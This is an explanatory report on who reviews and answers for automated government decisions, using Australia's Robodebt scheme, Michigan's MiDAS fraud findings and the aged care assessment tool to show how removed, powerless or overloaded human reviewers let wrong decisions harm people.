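# Automated decisions that harm people when no one is accountable for reviewing them

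## What counts as an automated decision, a reviewer and an accountable person

An automated decision is a result that software produces about a person and that affects their life. For example, a benefit payment stops, a bank closes an account, an insurer refuses to cover a treatment, or a tax office tells someone they owe money. The software may use machine learning or a short list of rules that an official wrote twenty years ago. Some results are wrong, as some human decisions are. Anyone who receives a wrong result needs a reviewer to look at the case again and an accountable person who has to answer for it, but sometimes neither exists.

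This section uses an invented case to illustrate its definitions. A mother of two receives a monthly child benefit that depends on her income. She is normally paid on the first of the month, but this year 1 April falls on a Saturday, so her employer pays April's wages on Friday 31 March, giving her two payments in March. Overnight, the benefit agency's software adds up her wages for the month and marks her claim "not entitled" because the total is above the income limit. Her benefit stops, and she receives an unsigned letter from the agency. She rings the helpline, where an adviser can see a status code and a date but cannot tell her who made the decision or reverse it.

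An *output* is whatever a system produces for one case, such as the mark on her claim, a score, a flag, a classification or a recommendation. Many outputs have no effect until a person or another program acts on them. The mark on her claim became an *automated decision* when the payment stopped. The term applies whether or not a human formally approves the output, so it would still apply if a clerk had approved the mark by clicking "confirm" on a batch of four hundred claims.

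Data protection law in Europe and the UK uses a narrower category, the *solely automated decision*. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, limits its provisions to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and "no meaningful human involvement". Their scope therefore depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful". In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the regulator's draft guidance excludes designing or building a system, because that work happens before there is any real decision to influence. By that standard, the programmer who wrote the income rule was not a human participant in this mother's case.

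A *reviewer* is a person who examines an output in one case, before or after it takes effect. The clerk who checks a flag before payments stop is a reviewer, and so is the appeals officer who opens the file afterwards. The *accountable person* is the named individual who must explain and justify an output and can face consequences for it. The helpline adviser is neither a reviewer nor an accountable person. One person may fill both roles in a small office. In a large agency, the reviewer sees single claims, while the accountable person answers for a class of outputs, most of which she will never see.

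Organisations have a motive to confuse the reviewer with the accountable person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who handled three hundred proposals a day and approved the freezes among them. The book argues that the organisation remained accountable and that his approvals were evidence of badly designed oversight. It calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The book presents its argument as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that runs an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

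### Accountability as a relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. He wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether an official was accountable, since the word often means little more than good behaviour. Under his definition, the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

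Suppose the mother takes her case to a tribunal. Someone from the agency has to explain why the software counts wages by calendar month. The tribunal can ask whether anyone considered that paydays move, find the answer inadequate and order the agency to pay. If any of these stages is missing, the accountability relationship fails. For example, the agency has no obligation to explain itself if it may decline to attend, and it is only publicizing its position if it may send a prepared statement and take no questions.

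Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, is necessary. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, which can include bad publicity, because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people their money back.

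Transparency is not enough to meet this definition. The agency could publish its income rule in full, which would help a tribunal, but nobody in particular would have to examine the rule and nobody at the agency would have to defend it. Accountability also differs from control. A minister controls the agency by ordering it to change the rule, while accountability comes afterwards, when somebody has to give reasons for what the agency did.

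Bovens's actor can be an organisation. Courts often proceed against the body as a whole so that they need not work out which official did what. The mother can therefore appeal against the agency without ever learning a name. In *Responsible AI by Design*, a university lecture, the computer scientist Rudzicz (2025) argues that if you cannot put one name next to a consequential decision, you have a governance process and no accountability. By Bovens's definition that goes too far, since an agency without a named official can still lose in court. But naming a person has a practical use, because an organisation can only explain itself through people. If nobody inside the agency has the duty to know why the rule counts wages the way it does, the agency can pay what the tribunal orders and stop somebody else's benefit by the same rule next month.

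### Causing, doing, paying and answering

Much of the confusion about who is responsible for an automated decision arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Three of them need to be distinguished from accountability here.

To begin with causation, Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. On that test, the employer's payroll office helped cause the benefit to stop by paying a day early, but nobody would think it must answer for the agency's decision.

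Then there is the task. A technician at the agency had the job of running the overnight batch, and ran it correctly.

Legal liability determines who must pay or suffer a penalty. The agency may owe the mother her arrears, and possibly compensation. It may also owe her less than she lost, because a negligence claim, for instance, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that is of a kind the duty covers. A party that did nothing wrong can also be liable, as when an employer must pay for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical systems, makes the general point that someone can bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed to the harm.

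The agency's head of child benefit would be the accountable person if the agency had given her that role. Although she did not write the rule or run the batch, she would have to explain the result to the tribunal and might lose her post over it.

None of this means she deserves blame. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" in a stricter sense, in which a person is open to blame only if she helped cause the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the outcome and fell short of a standard of care. Bovens's forum may hear her account and conclude that she did everything well. People easily confuse the two ideas, and worry about blame can distort an inquiry. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England's advice that investigators of patient-safety incidents avoid the word "cause" because readers strongly associate it with blame and liability.

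### Why a reviewer needs both authority and capacity

Suppose the agency responds to the complaint by appointing a reviewer. Whether this helps depends on two things, which *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines. The paper is about engineers who approve code written by AI agents, but its definitions also apply here.

*Authority* is the formal right to approve, change or stop a decision. It depends on the organisation's rules, and a person can have it without understanding anything about the case. *Capacity* is the ability to understand the decision well enough to answer for it. For Romanchuk and Bondar, this means the reviewer can reconstruct, in the time available, what information went into the decision, what the system did with that information and how the decision could have gone wrong. To do this, the reviewer needs time, attention and access to the original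 material as well as expertise.

Suppose a reviewer has capacity but no authority. She opens the mother's file, sees wages dated 1 March and 31 March, knows that the software adds up income by calendar month, and works out within two minutes why the payment stopped. She cannot restart it, so the family goes without. A second reviewer has full authority, but he gets only thirty seconds and a screen that reads "income over limit". He sees no reason to restart the payment, so the family still goes without.

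An agency might split capacity and authority between colleagues, so that an officer with capacity writes up the error and passes it to a manager with authority. If the manager understands the officer's reasoning, he has acquired capacity for this claim. If he signs whatever the officer sends him, the officer is in practice deciding. If he does neither, her note sits in a queue. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore require a single person or body to have both, and they use "responsibility vacuum" for a decision where no one does. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on real reviewers.

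European data protection authorities set out a similar pair of conditions in 2017. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, they wanted oversight by "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision", and they said organisations could not escape the rules by having employees rubber-stamp the software's output.

### Four ways a reviewer can be missing

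When the mother asks who reviewed her case, there are four different facts that could lie behind the adviser's silence.

- **There was no reviewer.** The software stopped the payment overnight and no employee looked at the claim, perhaps because the agency had abolished the check, or because two departments each assumed that the other was doing it.
- **There was a reviewer without authority.** A caseworker noticed the two paydays and left a note on the file, but only the system could lift the stop.
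- **There was a reviewer without capacity.** A caseworker could have lifted the stop. She had four hundred claims to clear that morning and a one-line summary of each.
- **There was a review but no record of it.** A caseworker read the file properly and reached a view, right or wrong, and nothing in the agency's records shows who she was or what she thought.

These all look the same to the mother, and an auditor may find them almost as hard to tell apart. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that a log contains the same approval event whether the approver studied the material or only glanced at a green light. A recorded approval is therefore weaker evidence of a review than it appears.

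The right remedy depends on which of these problems an agency has. Hiring more caseworkers doesn't help if they aren't allowed to change a result, and letting them change results helps little if they have only thirty seconds per claim. Separate sections below cover removed checks, powerless reviewers and overloaded reviewers, in that order. The report discusses unrecorded reviews later, along with what records must show.

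### The responsibility gap, and why ordinary software is the usual case

Philosophers have mostly approached the lack of an accountable person differently, by asking whether anyone can be blamed for what a learning machine does. The standard reference, *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), starts from the premise that responsibility depends on control. While a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, because she could learn from the manual what to expect. If a flaw makes the machine behave differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

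A machine that changes its own rules while in use does not fit this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's operator did nothing unusual. Nobody had enough control over the system to be fairly held responsible for the harm, and Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*.

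In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having a human expert check each result. The software is meant for remote places that have no pathologist, and nobody would need it if every machine came with an expert. That argument is fair for a remote clinic but much weaker for a benefits agency, which employs caseworkers and installed software to process more claims.

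Later writers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think nothing can close it, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty, with various constructive proposals in between. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) side partly with the fatalists. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave no actor able to answer for the outcome, however hard everyone tries. But they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again.

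None of this is needed to explain the mother's case, because somebody wrote the instruction to add up wages by calendar month. Matthias himself says that errors in conventional programs are always the programmer's and that people can find and fix them, though he was perhaps too optimistic. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) use benefit administration as the standard example of a hand-coded system, and they point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. Even a single readable rule can go wrong in practice. They give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may catch women on maternity leave.

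Still, most of the cases that follow involve software of this ordinary kind, and when no one reviews a decision, the usual reason is a choice about staffing, powers or time. Matthias lists economic reasons for leaving a machine unsupervised alongside reasons of principle, as though they had the same effect on responsibility, but their effects differ. An agency that could pay somebody to look at the mother's claim but doesn't has made a decision, and a tribunal can ask the people who made it why.

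## Decisions that take effect without any human check

Australia's federal government and the US state of Michigan each removed officials from decisions about welfare payments, and a public inquiry and several courts later examined who had chosen to do that and why. Neither automated system used machine learning. In both places, a mismatch between what a claimant declared and what an employer reported had been a reason for an official to investigate. Under the new systems, a mismatch that the claimant failed to explain was enough for a debt or a finding of fraud.

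### What Robodebt replaced

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the retired judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it and made 57 recommendations. The overview to the Commission's report, reprinted in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the department had worked before the scheme.

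DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Each year it chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies where an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before the department decided whether to raise a debt.

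Robodebt reversed this procedure. The department now acted on the tax office's income figure without confirming it with the employer or the recipient. It sent the recipient the figure and an instruction to respond online. If the recipient didn't respond, couldn't disprove the figure or agreed with it, software divided the income evenly across the period of employment, worked out an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, and it took the money out of current benefits. People no longer on benefits had to agree to a repayment plan, and those who ignored the demand faced debt collectors and could lose their tax refunds.

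The idea came from the DHS branch that looked for overpayments, whose staff were under pressure to process more cases. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved its development in February 2015. Cabinet agreed soon afterwards, and the government included the measure in a package in its May budget. It expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

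The projected saving depended on conducting reviews without officers. DHS proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, for a gross saving of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a review. Under the old procedure, officers reviewed 20,000 files a year and would have needed 43 years to finish. The estimate was also poor because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and the Commission thought that the files officers had already examined had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

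### How averaging produced debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn in each fortnight. The tax office's figure covered a whole period of employment, and employers did not have to specify that period more precisely than the financial year. The software converted this figure into fortnightly earnings by assuming that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She declares all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software divides it by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight.

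| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight | Error over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work, not on benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$13,000 too low |
| On benefit, not in work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$13,000 too high |

The two errors cancel out over the year, but the department calculated overpayments only for the fortnights in which she received benefit, when the average was too high. On its figures, she therefore failed to declare A$13,000, although she had none of that income while she was claiming. As with the two paydays that stopped the mother's child benefit, software assigned a correct total to the wrong period.

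The debt is smaller than the phantom income because benefits fall gradually as earnings rise. With invented rates, for example, her benefit might be A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would then reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights she would owe A$5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty would add A$585.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is steady, and before Robodebt officers used it in limited circumstances, usually after the recipient agreed that it matched what they had earned. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that DHS's own 2014 analysis of averaging without that safeguard found that just over 95 per cent of the debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but DHS should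 have concluded from it that averaging could not replace an officer's calculation.

### How the recipient came to carry the burden of proof

An officer who doubted a figure could compel an employer to produce records, but a recipient could only ask for them. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the DHS website had advised people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits.

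The department also made it hard to reach a person. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, staff who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers to the website.

Many people never knew there was anything to disprove, because DHS wrote to former recipients at the postal address or online account it had on file, which could be years out of date. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in its 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that most people would not reply. Replying could do just as much harm. Some people logged on, saw the right employer and the right total for the year, and confirmed it, without being warned that the department would spread that total over fortnights when they had not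 worked. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

### The legal warnings and what happened to them

DHS ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. DSS lawyers advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a DSS official advised strongly against the proposal in an email to his deputy secretary. The head of DSS did not recall receiving the advice, but called it "excellent advice" when he read it at the Commission's hearing.

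DHS staff had persuaded themselves that the law was no obstacle. Two officials, neither of them a lawyer, relied on a provision that permits a form of averaging in particular circumstances. The Commission found that they had completely misunderstood its effect.

The Attorney-General's Department summarises how DHS changed the wording after DSS objected. A DHS manager removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft of the brief to the minister. The final brief included DSS's view that the law would need to change, but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. When Morrison signed it, he agreed that the departments should work on that change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging or legal risk, and contained an assurance to ministers that the department would not change how it assessed income.

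The Royal Commission concluded that the manager had set out to mislead Cabinet, but it could not conclude that two colleagues involved in the editing had intended to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

The government had a second chance to stop the scheme after expanding it. In September 2016 DHS went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers had reviewed in a year. By January the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, including some that people first heard of from debt collectors. It had also published an account of a young man's suicide. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Ministers maintained that nothing about the system had changed, and a DSS lawyer supplied new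 advice, citing no statute or case, that the department could use averaging "as a last resort". DSS gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who was investigating, and produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it.

### How the scheme ended

The Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with its victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023). According to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), the government also cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. The Australian Greens, a political party, say in *Robodebt* that 453,000 people were affected, and attribute to the Commission a net cost to the government of A$565 million. The savings had failed even earlier, as the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

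The Commission wrote of Robodebt's automation that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. One reason it gave, also quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, was that the department issued debts on incorrect data "with no review". According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also criticised the system's rigidity, since coded rules stay in place until a person changes them. An officer who notices that a recipient has two short jobs in one year can ask about it the same day. Under Robodebt, someone would have had to notice the pattern across thousands of cases and then persuade the department to rewrite the rule.

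The lack of a human check was a key factor in the harm, but not the only one. In 2015, before the online system existed, DHS staff handled cases by hand under a version of the scheme, and they too relied on the tax office's figure to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond. Restoring human review would have helped only if the reviewers had also gone back to asking employers for records.

### How MiDAS found fraud

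The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment benefits for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it also decided whether claimants had committed fraud. The fullest description of the system comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, which claimants brought against agency officials and two contractors. The court was ruling on pretrial motions, so the description is a judge's reading of documents and testimony that no jury had evaluated.

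When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between an employer's report and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic mail and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that she did not mean to give false information. MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent, which fraud requires.

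The software usually issued its findings at night. It then generated the notices, and if 30 days passed without an appeal, it demanded repayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. After that, it tried to collect from the claimant's tax refunds, and the agency could also take money from her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, had stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. A questionnaire went to her online account in 2014. She said she had not seen it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. In May 2015, the agency demanded US$7,095 in benefits and a penalty of US$28,380.

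MiDAS also averaged income, spreading a claimant's wages for a quarter over its weeks. The district court called this "income-spreading" in an earlier opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (vLex). One claimant's notice listed wages of US$733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

The state's tender for the project asked for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the court's summary-judgment opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that helped write the tender, had elsewhere recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences for claimants were so harsh, even though that hesitation was a kind of human check.

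Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell which of two successive directors had received it. The later director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had authority over changes to MiDAS and switched off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Shortly afterwards, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. Michigan law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and the judge observed that MiDAS clearly did not qualify as a representative.

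### What the 93 per cent figure covers

In December 2016 Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had been wrong in 93 per cent of the fraud findings that the state had re-examined. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union body, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The sample was not random, because the 2016 review covered only cases that the computer had decided alone (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

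The state then reviewed the rest. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the state's final figures for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

| Review | Cases covered | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,427 decided by computer alone | 93% |
| Final, August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer alone | 85% |
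| Final, August 2017 | 22,589 that the computer passed to an investigator | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent, according to the final figures. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported refunds of US$20.8 million.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency stated that in most of the cases where a fraud finding was reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The "93 per cent wrong" figure therefore refers to the accusations of fraud, not to whether claimants owed money. The accusation still caused most of the harm, since it could turn a US$7,000 overpayment into a US$35,000 demand.

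The 44 per cent is in some ways the more worrying number, because the state withdrew that share of the findings even though the cases had gone to an investigator. This was partly due to the averaging of quarterly wages, which accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was about halfway through the cases with some staff involvement. Investigators roughly halved the error rate if the two groups of cases were alike, but the computer may have sent them different kinds of case, and the state did not test for that.

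### The lawsuits

Claimants sued in federal and state courts. In early 2017, the agency agreed to settle the first federal case. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the settlement made binding the practices the agency had adopted after switching off automatic findings. The agency also agreed to suspend collection and review the old cases. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy a computer identified.

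Compensation took longer. Three claimants brought the state case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). According to the State of Michigan (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class in 2019 to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many people MiDAS had accused earlier. In 2022, the court allowed the remaining class members to seek money from the state. They settled for US$20 million, and a judge approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

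The attempt to hold individual officials liable failed. In the federal appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) gave judgment for Geskey and Moffet-Massey because the remaining claimants had not shown that the agency's procedures violated any clearly established law. The ruling concerns when officials must pay damages and leaves open whether the procedures were any good.

### Where a person could have stopped a wrong decision

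In Robodebt, the last opportunity for a human check before a debt existed came when the recipient's time to respond ran out. Under the old procedure, an officer with an unexplained discrepancy would then have asked the employer for pay records. For someone who had worked half the year, these would have shown 13 fortnights with wages and 13 without. The Department of Human Services could still request the records, but it assigned nobody to do so because the expected savings came from skipping that step.

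In Michigan, the equivalent moment came when a file's status changed overnight from "pending adjudication" to "determination issued". Sometimes an employee who could have reviewed the case was already handling it. In one case before the district court, an employee typed a claimant's old answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud file, and about four hours later the software closed it with a finding of fraud. The employee had the answers at hand, but the procedure did not require an opinion on whether the claimant had lied.

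An employee might have made the same finding, because staff worked from the same rules. In the file of another claimant, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside almost every step, including the finding of fraud. Davison had moved house and said she never received her questionnaire. The post office returned one notice as undeliverable, and she later gave the agency her new address by telephone, but no one sent the questionnaire again. She won on appeal in 2017. After the agency put staff in charge of all fraud findings, a lawyer for claimants told Metro Times that the agency was still applying many of the same abusive standards through individuals.

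Both organisations could have kept a person in the process at less cost than reviewing every file in full. Calling recipients who had not answered, or asking employers for weekly figures, would have caught many of the errors, though Michigan later found that employers were often slow to supply the figures. Officials had previously made this kind of inquiry, and having a clerk only confirm that a deadline had passed would not have replaced that work.

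After MiDAS issued a finding, the people a claimant could reach were even less able to help. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected the debts, testified that she had no power to stop a collection, and that when claimants called her staff to dispute the decision itself, agency policy was to have them hang up and contact customer service.

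## Reviewers who are not allowed to change the result

The debt collectors in Michigan could talk to a claimant but had no power to help her. Some organisations withhold that power even from the people who handle the decision itself. An official interviews an applicant, types in the answers, reads the result off a screen and sends the letter, so a human takes part in every step. But if the answers determine the result, her judgement stops mattering once she has typed the last one. She can correct a wrong answer, but she can't change a plainly unsuitable result when all the answers are right.

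In Australian aged care, the law does not let assessors change the software's result. In the country's unemployment benefits system, Parliament let officials decide from 2022 whether to cancel a payment, but the software went on cancelling payments for more than two years without giving them that choice.

### What aged care assessors enter and what the rules decide

Since November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded care at home have had to answer a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor visits or calls and records the answers in a web portal, in an app or on paper, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). Not all assessors are clinicians.

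The questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and include 11 separately validated tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Another algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department insists none of this is artificial intelligence because the process follows rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025.

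Somebody had to decide which answers should lead to which level. The best method would be to assess many people, record the care they turned out to need, and check whether that care produced good results. The article in Hindustan Times found no public evidence that the government had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need, and experts could reasonably disagree. Each of the 11 tools also has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines the tools. An error of one level leaves a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year better or worse off.

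Some people fit the rules badly. One family told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, which describes the complaint, rightly adds that one family's account is not a statistical test of the system. But according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, and in June 2026 the government announced a priority route for people who have it. That route helps people with one diagnosis, while an assessor with the power to change a result could have helped anyone whose condition the rules handled badly, on the day she met them.

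### How assessors lost the override

The tool's designers had intended assessors to be able to change its results. HelloCare reports that the software included override buttons and that a May 2025 guide explicitly allowed assessors to accept or adjust the results. The tool went live without the override.

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove this power dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government delivered that budget in May 2024, so if the officials were right, it had decided to remove the power a year before the guide offered it to assessors. The Senate also heard that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the removal, Liao reports. Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for, and the answer amounted to running the algorithm.

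Current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), so restoring the buttons would not be enough to restore that power. Assessors still help prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits the system's result sets.

The department has nevertheless blamed inappropriate results on the assessors who entered the answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That is fair if an assessor recorded that someone can climb stairs when he can't, but unfair if the assessor answered every question correctly, disagreed with the result and couldn't change it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) puts responsibility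 on the public institutions that design and run such systems.

### The case for consistency

The government had a serious reason for removing the override. Aged care funding is limited, and the department describes standardisation as a way to share it consistently and equitably. If assessors could change results, two people with the same needs might receive packages A$20,000 apart because one had a more generous assessor. Families who knew how to argue would probably do better. The department would also have to supervise those judgements across many outside organisations. It awarded them A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts in December 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

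The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, noted that equity problems were already common under the earlier arrangements.

But fixed rules produce consistent results only if assessors answer the questions consistently, and the same council reported that uneven training was leading to different assessments. Without an override, assessors can therefore still influence the result through the answers they choose, and their disagreement is much harder to see there than in a recorded override. Consistent rules can also be wrong. The article in Hindustan Times warns that the algorithm may systematically set funding below the level that experts would choose.

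The government could have kept an override but limited it, for example by requiring written reasons and a colleague's agreement, then comparing how often different assessors used it. An assessor who changed half her results would have stood out. If assessors everywhere kept changing the results for people with the same condition, the department would have learned that a rule needed attention.

### What a review can change

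A person who disagrees with the result can ask for a review. There were 989 requests after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June 2026, and Liao gives the outcomes of most of those.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
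| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions that they either affirmed or changed. That is a high rate, but it is weak evidence about the decisions nobody challenged, because people with a poor result have more reason to ask for a review. Publicity about the tool may also have contributed to the increase in requests.

These reviewers can evidently reach a different result, but the figures do not show how. This matters because an Australian tribunal that reviews a decision on its merits generally has only the powers of the original decision-maker. On that principle, it could find that an assessor had recorded the wrong answer about someone's memory and substitute the funding level that follows from the right one. It would have more difficulty if the applicant accepted every answer but objected to the rule that converts the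 answers into a funding level.

In July 2026 the government announced an escalation route that lets assessors refer results in complex cases to the department. Liao explains that assessors can change what goes into the system under this arrangement, but the algorithm still determines the funding. An assessor who stands by her answers can therefore improve the result only by recording something she believes is less accurate. The file would then describe a frailer person than the one she met, with no record that she disagreed with the rules. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the route as sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and a clear explanation of how to appeal.

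### What the Ombudsman found in aged care

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably, and called it a "technological black box" because the public could not find out how answers produced results. The department had released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed the release but, according to EconoTimes, said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

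The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They are therefore weak evidence about the system now in use, and no evidence that it works well without an override. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that he also found the department had not verified whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed. This finding strengthens the case for better checks on assessments, but a government worried about unqualified assessors might hesitate to give them more power.

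Anderson objects that nobody at the point of assessment can correct a result that is clearly wrong, and this holds even if such results are rare. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so his investigation cannot show that assessors would do better.

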